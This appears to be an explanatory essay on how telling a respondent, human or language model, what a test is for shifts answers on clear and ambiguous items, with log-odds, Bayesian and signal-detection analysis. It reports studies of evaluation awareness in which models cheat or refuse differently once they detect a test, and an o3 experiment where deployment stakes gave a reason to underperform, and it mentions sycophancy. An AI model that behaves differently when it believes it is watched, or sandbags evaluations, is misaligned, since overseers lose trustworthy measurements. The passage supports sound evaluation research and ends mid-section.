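# How disclosing a test's purpose affects answers on clear and ambiguous cases

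## What it means to disclose a test's purpose, and what makes a case ambiguous

People sometimes answer a question differently once they know why someone is asking it. Psychologists have worried since at least the early 1960s that volunteers who guess the point of an experiment will change their behaviour to fit it. AI developers now worry about the same thing in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers judge a model's safety partly by testing it, and a model that recognises a test may act differently in ordinary use. The idea that knowing the purpose sways close calls and leaves obvious cases alone is partly true for a simple arithmetical reason, but the rest of it needs evidence.

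For example, a respondent, either a person or a model, might label a chatbot's replies "safe" or "unsafe". One reply tells a user to keep bleach in its own bottle and never mix it with other cleaners. Another helps a user who has announced a plan to poison a colleague. A third explains how to pick a common door lock to a user who hasn't said whose door it is. The respondent first labels the replies with no context, then labels them again after reading one added line saying that the labels feed a safety audit.

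Each reply is an item, and the surrounding text that describes the situation is the *frame*. Here the frame changes while the wording of the items stays the same. A *neutral frame* doesn't mention a test or its purpose, and the *baseline rate* is how often a respondent, or a group of respondents, gives a certain answer under it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under a neutral frame the respondent marks the bleach reply unsafe 1 per cent of the time, the poison reply 99 per cent and the lock reply 50 per cent. The bleach and poison replies are *clear-cut items* because their baseline rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the lock reply is an *ambiguous item* because its rate is far from both.

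### Four things an experimenter can tell the respondent

*Purpose disclosure* means telling the respondent, truly or falsely, what a test is supposed to find out or decide. Experimenters often combine it with other information, and the phrase "we told them it was a test" can refer to at least four different messages.

| What the respondent learns | A line that would convey it in the labelling task |
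|---|---|
| That this is a test | "This is an evaluation." |
| What the test measures | "We are measuring how well you spot dangerous advice." |
| Which result the tester expects | "Careful labellers mark about half of these replies unsafe." |
| What follows from the score | "If you mark more than half unsafe, we will withdraw the chatbot." |

Strictly speaking, the only lines that disclose a purpose are those about what the test measures and what happens as a result of the score. Simply announcing a test doesn't reveal its purpose, and a tester can state an expected result without explaining why anyone wants it. From the audit line in the example, the respondent learns what the labels are for, but is also encouraged to guess that the auditors care about danger and would rather see a false alarm than a miss.

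Telling a model a test's objective can affect its behaviour more than telling it only that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI models on long tasks where they encounter warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Only telling a model that it was under evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the correct objective changed the rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one changed it in the opposite direction.

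*HarvestBench* (2026), which tested models in a game where they can accept a loss to avoid running over animals, found less uniform effects. It ran thirty games under each of two altered briefings. The first told models only that the game was an evaluation and that their actions were being recorded. Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19 to 10 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's did not change significantly. The second told models that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, and both models' rates dropped below 1 per cent. However, this briefing also added a scored dimension to the game, so a model could now spare the animals simply to score well, however it interpreted the test.

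A bare announcement sometimes matters, but in both studies naming the objective mattered more. Many real cues fall between the two. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and, by its own account, very tentative experiment that added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53. Because the line both announces a test and vaguely hints at what the test measures, the experiment does not show whether the announcement or the hint lowered the rate.

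A respondent can know what a test measures without knowing which answer the tester wants. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, point out that a model can correctly identify a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) but misjudge the wanted answer. It may conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when the testers hoped it would refuse a dangerous one. In the labelling task, a respondent who learns of the audit might decide either that the auditors want vigilance or that they want few false alarms, and these two guesses would shift its answer on the lock reply in opposite directions.

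Researchers can also vary only a test's consequences, as in an experiment Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe. OpenAI's researchers gave versions of its o3 model a question-and-answer test and told them it was an evaluation. In one version of the test, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below it would. During training, the models reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation, but only when a high score would block deployment, which gave them a reason to underperform.

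Being watched is different from being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared notes placed before harmful requests in six languages. A note saying that the provider logs responses for service quality raised refusals by 2.5 percentage points over a note describing ordinary deployment. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation, scored by a red team (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour), raised them by 13.8 points. The second note also names safety as the subject and says who is scoring, so the gap between the two figures can't be attributed to the mention of a test alone. Both increases are measured against the deployment note, which is itself a cue and not a neutral baseline.

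### What respondents work out for themselves

A respondent who is told nothing about a test can still guess its purpose. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for the cues that tell participants what an experiment is about or what the experimenter expects of them. The standard source, Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), opens with a remark from 1908 about subjects' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". Orne's later summary, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), describes the subject as an active participant whose view of the whole situation can profoundly affect what he does. An explicit statement of purpose is one such cue, but so are the room, the procedure and the choice of questions, and an experimenter cannot remove them all. For example, a person who labels forty chatbot replies in a row, half of them about poisons and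 locks, will form some idea of what the exercise is for.

The nearest equivalent for models is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Recent models are good at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. For each model, it selected up to five questions from a pool of twenty that best separated the two groups, then scored each transcript by the share of those questions the model answered with "evaluation".

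The result is given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The most recent of the twelve came out in March 2026, so today's models probably do better.

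These figures partly reflect which model wrote each transcript. Every judge found conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and differences between the generating models accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts. More importantly, Li and colleagues measured a capability by asking about it. They treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, and do not address its propensity, meaning how readily it considers the question on its own and acts on the answer.

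They also worry that a question that mentions evaluation may nudge the model towards answering "evaluation". If the nudge raises all transcripts' scores equally, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but if it raises the scores of ambiguous real-use transcripts more than those of obvious tests, the measurement is biased. They had no way to check which happens, because any question they could ask might nudge the model to some degree.

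What models do unasked is harder to pin down, and the available numbers measure different things.

- **Stated recognition.** During one stage of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya.
- **Recognition that affects a choice.** Anthropic's investigators read the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports, they connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about which way those choices went, or how far.
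- **Internal traces.** *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models and could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

A model can therefore represent the distinction internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they involve. Recognition also depends on the test material. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers found that recognition rates were close to those of real use in simulated deployments, but not in traditional evaluations.

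In the labelling task, the neutral frame leaves the test's purpose unstated, but the respondent may have guessed much of it. If the respondent already suspects a safety test, the audit line adds little new information, and the difference between the two rounds of labelling then understates how much believing in an audit affects its answers.

### Three senses of "ambiguous"

"Ambiguous" has at least three meanings, which are easy to miss in the lock reply because it seems to fit all of them. A case may be ambiguous because the respondent's answers vary from one occasion to the next, because competent judges disagree, or because the question is underspecified, meaning that the item lacks a fact or the instructions lack a definition needed to answer it.

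A respondent's answers to an item can vary simply because the item is difficult. Suppose a long reply about a child's medicine gives one dose that is ten times too high. A layperson who labels the reply repeatedly might catch the error on some readings and miss it on others, even though pharmacists would all call the reply unsafe and the question leaves out nothing they need.

Labellers can also disagree without any of them wavering. If one labeller marks every lock-picking reply unsafe and another marks every one safe, neither is in doubt, but their combined baseline rate is 50 per cent. An item can therefore be ambiguous for a group even when it is clear to each member. If a study reports only the pooled rate, readers cannot tell whether individual labellers were unsure or the group was split between two firm views.

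Li and colleagues report a transcript on which judges disagreed. It asks for a spreadsheet modelling a company's profit and loss, and includes the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence that the task was artificial. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, reasoning that real workflows also include review. Opus described the grading language as "the most definitive signal", which does not sound hesitant, but one label per model is not enough to show whether it would give the same answer again.

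The same study gives an example of underspecification. On transcripts from that source, a collection of realistic office work called GDPval, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but nearly always did when asked where the interaction had come from. Although its answers were consistent under each wording, "Is this a test?" is still underspecified, because a benchmark can contain a practical task and the question doesn't specify whether origin or motivation should decide.

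Labellers can also agree on an underspecified item because they share a habit. Suppose the instructions don't specify whether "unsafe" means dangerous in this user's hands or in anyone's. A group of labellers might all give users the benefit of the doubt and mark the lock reply safe every time. The reply would then be clear-cut by its baseline rate, but the instructions would still lack information that a line about an audit might supply by suggesting a stricter reading. From here on, "ambiguous" has the baseline-rate meaning unless otherwise stated, because that meaning can be measured before anyone discloses a purpose.

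### The claims to test

The intuition that disclosure mainly affects ambiguous cases contains two claims, and testers often draw a further one from it.

1. Ambiguous items move most in percentage points.
2. Ambiguous items also move most in log-odds.
3. An item that does not move reveals a robust disposition.

Suppose the audit line raises "unsafe" labels from 50 to 67 per cent for the lock reply, from 1 to 2 per cent for the bleach reply and from 99 to 99.5 per cent for the poison reply. Claim 1 clearly holds. Claim 2 concerns *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the share of "unsafe" answers. This scale has no floor or ceiling. The odds of an "unsafe" label roughly doubled for each reply, so all three moved by about the same amount in log-odds. This is a *uniform shift*, and claim 2 is false in this case. Claim 2 requires a *selective shift*, which moves some items further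 than others in log-odds, and the ambiguous items must be the ones that move further.

Claim 3 matters most to anyone who wants to use a test, because it would let a tester infer a respondent's settled tendencies from the answers that didn't change. A *robust item* has to meet a higher standard. Someone must have shown, with enough data, that answers to it change by less than a stated amount across frames. Fifty labels of the bleach reply under each frame would usually include no more than one or two marked "unsafe", so the doubling would go unnoticed.

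A model's lack of response to one disclosure is also weak evidence of how it will respond to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no detectable change when told that the *HarvestBench* game was an evaluation, but it almost stopped killing animals when the experimenters counted the animals in its score. A model can also give the same answer for different reasons after a disclosure. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that announcing an alignment test changed both the level of models' judgments and the priorities those judgments revealed, even though the strategic facts were identical. The answer would not have changed on a case where the old and new priorities agreed.

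## Why the same push moves a close call more than a clear one

In the labelling example, the audit line shifted all three replies by the same amount in log-odds, but the lock reply moved the most in percentage points. That difference came entirely from converting log-odds into percentages, and a little algebra shows how large it should be.

### From log-odds to percentage points

Write p for the probability of an "unsafe" label and L for its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Solving for p gives the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle:

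p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The slope of this curve is the rate at which the probability changes as the log-odds change. Differentiating gives e^(−L) / (1 + e^(−L))², which is the product of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) and e^(−L) / (1 + e^(−L)). Those two factors are p and 1 − p. A small shift d in log-odds therefore changes the probability by about

p(1 − p)d

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and to just under 0.01 at p = 0.01. *Predicted Change for a Continuous Explanatory Variable* gives the same formula for logistic regression, with the coefficient of an explanatory variable in place of d.

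If a disclosure lowers the log-odds of some answer by 0.3 on every item, it multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(−0.3), or 0.741. On an item where the answer has a probability of 40 per cent, the odds fall from 0.667 to 0.494, so the new probability is 0.494 / 1.494, or 33.1 per cent.

| Baseline rate | Rate after the shift | Change in points | Estimate from p(1 − p)d | Fall as a share of the baseline |
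|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | −2.4 | −2.7 | 24% |
| 40% | 33.1% | −6.9 | −7.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 42.6% | −7.4 | −7.5 | 15% |
| 96% | 94.7% | −1.3 | −1.2 | 1% |

The same push moved the 50 per cent item nearly six times as many percentage points as the 96 per cent item.

For large shifts the approximation breaks down, and the item that changes most is one that starts on one side of 50 per cent and ends equally far on the other. With a shift of −2, an item at 73 per cent falls to 27, a drop of 46 points, while an item at 50 per cent falls by only 38. An item at 88 per cent also falls by 38 points, and even one at 96 per cent falls by about 20. A strong enough push can therefore produce large changes on items that looked fairly clear, even when the push is the same for every item.

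### When Bayes' rule predicts a uniform shift

So far the uniform shift has been an assumption. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a case in which it follows exactly. Let x be the text of a reply, and suppose the respondent is unsure whether the reply is dangerous or safe:

P(dangerous | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(dangerous) / P(safe)] × [P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe)]

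The first bracket holds the prior odds, which are what the respondent expects before reading the reply. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the text itself points to danger. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Now suppose the audit line only raises the share of replies that the respondent expects to be dangerous, from one in five to one in three. The prior odds go from 1/4 to 1/2, so the log prior odds rise by ln 2, about 0.69. The likelihood ratio stays the same because it depends on the reply's wording, which has not changed. The log odds of danger therefore rise by the same 0.69 for the bleach, lock and poison replies. If the respondent labels a reply "unsafe" with the same probability that it assigns to the reply being dangerous, the odds of an "unsafe" label double for all three, as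 they did in the invented figures.

Changing the stakes can have the same effect. To minimize expected loss, a respondent should answer "unsafe" whenever the posterior odds of danger exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If the audit doubles the loss from a miss, this threshold drops by 0.69 in log-odds for every reply. A respondent who applied the rule perfectly would always give the same reply the same label, so the argument needs some randomness in how the respondent weighs the evidence. If that randomness follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every reply, lowering the threshold again adds one constant to each reply's log-odds of being labeled "unsafe".

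The argument fails when the disclosure changes how respondents weigh particular evidence. A respondent who learns that the audit concerns burglary may read any mention of locks as a stronger sign of danger but think no differently about bleach. The shift is then selective, because the disclosure has changed the likelihood ratio of the lock reply but not that of the bleach reply.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the Bayesian equation to language models. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, and varied its strength. They treated steering as a change to the prior and examples in the prompt as evidence. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, including some typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic character.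 Within a moderate range of steering strengths, the share of answers that matched the character followed the S-shaped curve that a steady change in log-odds produces. Across five sets of questions, the fitted equation's predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

This is good support for the general form of the equation, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many questions, and averages can follow a smooth curve even if individual questions shift by different amounts. A steering vector is also very different from a sentence about what a test is for.

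Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, comes closer by varying a sentence in the prompt and measuring the effect on each item. Models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, after being told that either about 20 per cent or about 80 per cent of the texts in the study were AI-generated. This told them what result to expect but not the purpose of the study. Moving from 20 to 80 per cent raises the prior odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds of answering "AI" should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Laubrock calculated the log-odds from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answer words, so a shift is visible even on texts where the model would always choose the same word.

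The six base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 on average. Within each model, though, the shift was nearly the same for every text, with a standard deviation of at most 0.33. After training as assistants, five of the six shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied considerably between texts, with standard deviations of up to 3.14. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21, about as much as its base version. Part of the increase arose because the trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. The shift also depended on wording, and in the trained Gemma 3 4B it dropped from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first.

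A uniform shift therefore described the base models fairly well but most of the assistants badly, and assistants are the models most people use and developers test. But uneven shifts alone do not support claim 2, because they could vary widely between texts without being larger on the ambiguous ones.

### Which item moves most depends on the scale

Which item the shift of −0.3 affected most depends on how the change is measured. In percentage points, the item at 50 per cent moved most. In log-odds, all four items moved equally. Relative to its starting value, the item at 10 per cent fell most, losing almost a quarter of its "yes" answers, while the item at 50 per cent lost 15 per cent. For still rarer answers, the relative fall approaches 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent.

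The relative change can be the one that matters when the rare answer is a dangerous act. Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission in one task out of a thousand. The same shift would lower the rate from 0.1 to 0.074 per cent, and a tester working in percentage points would probably call the behaviour stable. Over a million tasks, though, deletions would fall from 1,000 to 741. If the shift occurs only in tests, because only then is the model told it is being tested, the tester will underestimate deletions in ordinary use by about a quarter.

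Claim 2 asserts an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor (the frame) depends on another (how ambiguous the item is). Psychologists met the same difficulty with interactions in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, asked when an interaction in response probabilities reveals anything about the process behind them. In his invented example, people recall material after 5 and after 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops more steeply in one condition. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, because the percentage of correct answers is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information, and the researcher rarely knows the curve that relates the two. Of the four possible curves Loftus drew, two preserved the difference in forgetting, one eliminated it and one reversed it.

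In the audit example, the push moves the close call by 17 percentage points and the clear one by 1, so there is an interaction in percentage points. There is none in log-odds, where both move by the same amount. Garcia Marques et al. (2014) list several names for this kind of interaction, including "removable" and "uninterpretable".

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps larger values larger. If the audit line made "unsafe" labels more common for the lock reply and less common for the bleach reply, no such rescaling could make these opposite changes equal. The same is true if the rate of "unsafe" labels changes for one reply and stays exactly the same for the other, though a tester can rarely establish that a rate near zero hasn't changed.

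Loftus notes that with at least three items and three frames, researchers can also use a check called double cancellation. Suppose that on some scale every frame adds a fixed push to every item. Call the items r, q and p and the frames a, b and c. If r under b scores higher than q under c, and q under a scores higher than p under b, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides shows that r under a must score higher than p under c. In one of Loftus's examples, the first two conditions hold, at 70 per cent against 65 and 45 against 35, but r under a is 50 per cent and p under c is 55, so no scale can make the pushes uniform. The check does not assume log-odds, so it is useful to anyone who doubts that log-odds are the right scale.

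Research on voting offers a real example of a removable interaction. In a classic analysis of U.S. turnout, Wolfinger and Rosenstone had reported that restrictive registration laws discourage less educated people from voting more than better educated people. Nagler (1991), in *The Effect of Registration Laws and Education on U.S. Voter Turnout*, traced this result to their method. They had looked for the interaction in probabilities predicted by a model with an S-shaped curve, where the same underlying effect can change the probability of voting by different amounts in different groups. After correcting for this, Nagler found no extra deterrent for the less educated. Percentage points are still the right measure of how many votes a law prevents in each group, but they don't measure how strongly the law works on each person.

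Nagler (1994), in *Scobit*, points out that logit models, which work in log-odds, and probit models, which use a normal curve instead of a logistic one, both assume that sensitivity is greatest at a probability of 0.5. A researcher who fits either model therefore cannot report this pattern as a finding. Nagler proposed a different distribution for cases where the assumption is doubtful.

Even the choice between logit and probit affects claim 2. A probit model converts each rate to a z-score, the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of the area lies. A z-score shift that lowers a 50 per cent item to 42.6 per cent lowers a 96 per cent item to 94.1, compared with 94.7 in the logistic calculation. In log-odds, the 96 per cent item moves by 0.41 and the 50 per cent item by 0.30. A push that is equal across items in z-scores therefore appears larger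 for clear-cut items when measured in log-odds.

Converting to log-odds can also show when the S-shaped curve does not explain a difference between two models. In peralice's tentative experiment, the added line cut cheating much more in Claude Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1. The two models started from different rates, but that does not account for the gap, because the log-odds fell by about 1.9 for Fable 5.2 and by only 0.16 for Fable 5.1. A drop of 0.16 would have left Fable 5.2 cheating about 30 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent.

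### Telling a stricter respondent from a sharper one

Disclosure might make a labeller more willing to call any reply unsafe, or better at spotting which replies are dangerous. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each reply gives the labeller some amount of evidence of danger, and that the labeller answers "unsafe" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the *response criterion*. *Discriminability* is how much the evidence from dangerous replies differs from the evidence from safe ones, and it does not depend on where the labeller puts the cut-off.

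An experimenter can estimate both from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous replies that the labeller marks unsafe, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of safe replies that it marks unsafe. With z for the z-score of a rate, discriminability d′ and criterion c are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A labeller with a lower c says "unsafe" more readily. Suppose that under the neutral frame a labeller marks 80 per cent of dangerous replies and 20 per cent of safe ones unsafe. Then d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. After the audit line, the figures are 89 and 33 per cent. The labeller's c has fallen to −0.4 but d′ is still 1.68, so the labeller has become stricter but no better at telling dangerous replies from safe ones. If the figures had been 89 and 11 per cent, c would have stayed at 0 and d′ would have risen to about 2.5. A study that used only dangerous replies would find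 the same rise from 80 to 89 per cent in both cases, so its results could not show whether c or d′ had changed.

Moving the labeller's cut-off mostly affects the replies whose evidence lies near it. The labeller marks these replies unsafe on some readings and safe on others, so a shift in strictness alone is enough to make claim 1 true.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both quantities in 13 language models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, which is the text a developer places before the user's request. The eight families of prompts each had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or sticking to the evidence. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a fallback rule for doubtful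 cases. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

Prompt family affected the criterion more than discriminability. Gupta and Tanwisuth report a partial eta squared (the share of variation associated with one factor after setting aside variation due to the others) of .286 for the criterion and .080 for discriminability. As one would guess, prompts about refusing were the strictest, with an average c of 0.302, and prompts about answering were the least strict, with 0.553. The difference ran in the same direction in all 13 models. At a d′ of about 2.4, close to the study's average, those criteria mean refusing roughly 81 versus 74 per cent of unsafe requests and 7 versus 4 per cent of safe ones. The same change in strictness therefore changes the refusal rate by seven points for unsafe requests and three for safe ones, whose refusal rate is closer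 to zero.

More explicit prompts had a similar effect. As the wording went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

The prompts mainly changed strictness, but discriminability also differed somewhat between families. It averaged 2.46 under prompts about answering and 2.25 under prompts about evidence. This difference moves the z-scores of the two rates about 0.1 each in opposite directions, while the difference in criterion between the refusing and answering prompts moves each z-score by 0.25.

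The evidence on the strongest models is limited. Ten open-weight models each answered 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 because of the cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore repeated the analysis on the ten open-weight models alone, and again on all 13 models with the same 28 requests.

| Models and requests | Effect of prompt family on criterion | Effect on discriminability |
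|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all requests each answered | .286 | .080 |
| Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | .360 | .063 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | .215 | .060 |

The criterion changes more each time. But only eight of the 28 shared requests were unsafe, so one changed refusal under a single prompt moves the hit rate by 12.5 points.

A larger difficulty is that these prompts gave instructions and did not disclose a purpose. A model given "Be safety-first when responding" has an instruction to follow, whereas a model given "This is a safety evaluation" has to infer which answers the testers want. Gupta and Tanwisuth also left the condition with no system prompt out of the main test, so their figures compare one instruction with another and not with a neutral frame. Their study shows that a few lines of surrounding text can change a model's strictness much more than its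 judgment, but whether a statement of purpose does the same is still untested.

Laubrock's experiment provides some evidence from a sentence that states the share of AI texts but gives no instruction. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whichever share it had read, so the experiment could not detect a change in the criterion. On average, the criterion changed by 1.19, while discriminability changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction.

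Both formulas assume that the evidence from dangerous items varies as much as the evidence from safe ones, which may not be true in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found unequal variation under every condition. The usual measure is a slope, which equals 1 when the two variances match. Most of Cacioli's slopes were between about 0.5 and 0.85. If the slope is 0.6 and a labeller's false alarm rate rises from 16 to 50 per cent only because the labeller has become stricter, the calculated d′ will fall by 0.4 even though the evidence is exactly as informative as before. Small changes in d′ that accompany large changes in c, including those in the two studies above, may therefore not reflect a change in how informative the evidence is.

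If ambiguous items move most in percentage points after a test's purpose is disclosed, the disclosure may have acted more strongly on those items, or it may have made the respondent slightly stricter about everything. Both explanations predict claim 1, so observing it does little to support claim 2. A larger movement on clear-cut items would be more informative. A uniform shift of 0.3 in log-odds moves an item by at most 7.5 percentage points, and it moves an item at 4 per cent by little more than one point. If the item at 4 per cent moved by ten points while items near 50 per cent moved by seven, the disclosure must have acted more strongly on the clear-cut item.

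## Why an unsure respondent gives the stated purpose more weight

A uniform shift is enough to make ambiguous items move furthest in percentage points, but Claim 2 needs a reason why disclosure would affect an unsure respondent more strongly. Psychologists have proposed two reasons that seem plausible here. The respondent may use the purpose to work out what the question means or which answer is right. Or it may want to give the answer that the purpose makes look good, but do so only when it can defend that answer.

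### The purpose as information

People treat a questionnaire much like a conversation. They assume the researcher included everything for a reason, and they use the surrounding material to work out what an unclear question is about. Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991), in *Semantic and Pragmatic Aspects of Context Effects in Social and Psychological Research*, asked German students for their opinion of an "educational contribution" that did not exist. Students who had just answered a question about the money Sweden pays its students liked the idea better than those who had just answered one about American tuition fees. Each group had inferred from the preceding question whether students would receive the contribution or pay it.

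*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four steps: interpreting the question, recalling relevant beliefs, combining them into a judgement and choosing a response. A stated purpose could affect any of these steps, but an underspecified question leaves the most room for it to affect interpretation. In the labelling task, a respondent that reads that the labels will be used in a safety audit might infer that auditors care about what anyone could do with a reply, not only the user who asked. It would then take "unsafe" in the stricter sense and label the lock reply unsafe.

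A little algebra shows which items this chain would move. Let w be the probability that the respondent takes "unsafe" in the strict sense. Let s be its rate of "unsafe" labels for a reply when it does, and l its rate when it considers only this user. The overall rate is

p = ws + (1 − w)l

If the disclosure raises w by Δw and changes nothing else, the rate changes by Δw(s − l). The rates in the table are invented, and w rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The table includes the reply that gives the wrong dose of a child's medicine, an error a layperson catches about half the time.

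| Reply | Rate on the strict reading | Rate on the lenient reading | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Lock | 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% |
| Medicine | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Poison | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The lock reply shifts by about 1.05 in log-odds and the others do not shift at all, so the effect is selective on any scale. Judging by its baseline rate, the medicine reply is just as ambiguous as the lock reply, but it does not shift because both readings of "unsafe" give the same result. If disclosure works by settling what a question means, claim 2 holds for underspecified items but not for items that are merely difficult.

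A respondent can also understand the question but doubt its answer. It may treat the purpose as evidence, reasoning that nobody would audit these replies unless some of them were dangerous. That inference changes only the prior odds, so it produces a uniform shift. The shift would be selective only if the respondent consulted the purpose just when its own reading of the item left it in doubt, perhaps because looking for outside hints takes effort and is pointless once the answer is obvious.

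### Doubt and disapproval

Conformity researchers have long asked whether people rely on outside hints mainly when they are in doubt. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A study of normative and informational social influences upon individual judgment*, distinguished two reasons for going along with others. Under *informational influence*, which depends on doubt, a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. Under *normative influence*, which does not, a person goes along to meet others' expectations or avoid their disapproval, and may privately disagree.

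Normative influence can be strong on clear-cut items. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students said aloud which lines matched in length after a group of actors had answered. On the trials where the actors all gave the same wrong answer, about 36 per cent of the students' answers followed the group. Students who did the task alone made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of those trials. The difference is more than 4 in log-odds, enough to move an item from 50 per cent to almost 99 per cent. Some of the students who yielded said afterwards that they had known the right answer and had not wanted to seem out of step. Others had come to doubt what they saw, so the influence was not purely normative.

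Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, varied both the participants' doubt and the test's stated purpose. LibreTexts' *Situational Determinants Of Conformity* describes the procedure. Participants saw a photograph of a person and then tried to pick that person out of a line-up of four. Two other students, who worked for the experimenters, answered first and gave the same wrong answer. In the easy version, the photograph stayed up for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the difficult version, the photograph stayed up for half a second and the line-up for one second.

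The experimenters told some participants that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability, and that the most accurate would receive $20. They told the others that it was part of a pilot study and that their decisions were not that important. On the difficult version, participants who thought the task important conformed 51 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the others. On the easy version, they conformed less than the others.

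Because the two changes go in opposite directions, this interaction cannot come from the choice of scale, unlike most of those in the previous section. The obvious explanation is that people who badly want to be right rely on what they saw when they have had a good look, and on other people's judgment when they have not. So a statement about what a test measures can affect answers to clear and unclear items quite differently.

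The experiment is not a close test of claim 2. The "important" message combined what the task measured with a cash prize, and the comparison group heard a different message, so no one answered under a neutral frame. More importantly, the stated purpose changed how much weight participants gave to the wrong answers they had just heard, but did not itself favour either answer. A labeller working alone hears no one else's answers, and would have to rely on whatever hints the audit line and the other replies offer.

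Later studies have not settled how incentives affect conformity either. *The power of social influence*, a replication and extension of Asch's experiment, calls the evidence on money limited and inconclusive. It cites one study in which individual payments reduced conformity in predictions of stock prices, and another in which they produced more conformity than collective payments in an estimation task. Stock prices are hard to predict, so the pattern that Baron and colleagues found would have suggested more conformity in the first study.

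### Language models under pushback from a user

An experimenter can measure a language model's uncertainty directly by asking it the same question many times. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. Their method, MUSE, relates a model's uncertainty to how readily it gives in when a user suggests another answer. Giving in this way is usually called *sycophancy*, and researchers mostly blame training that rewards responses people like. Guo and colleagues suspected that uncertainty caused some of it.

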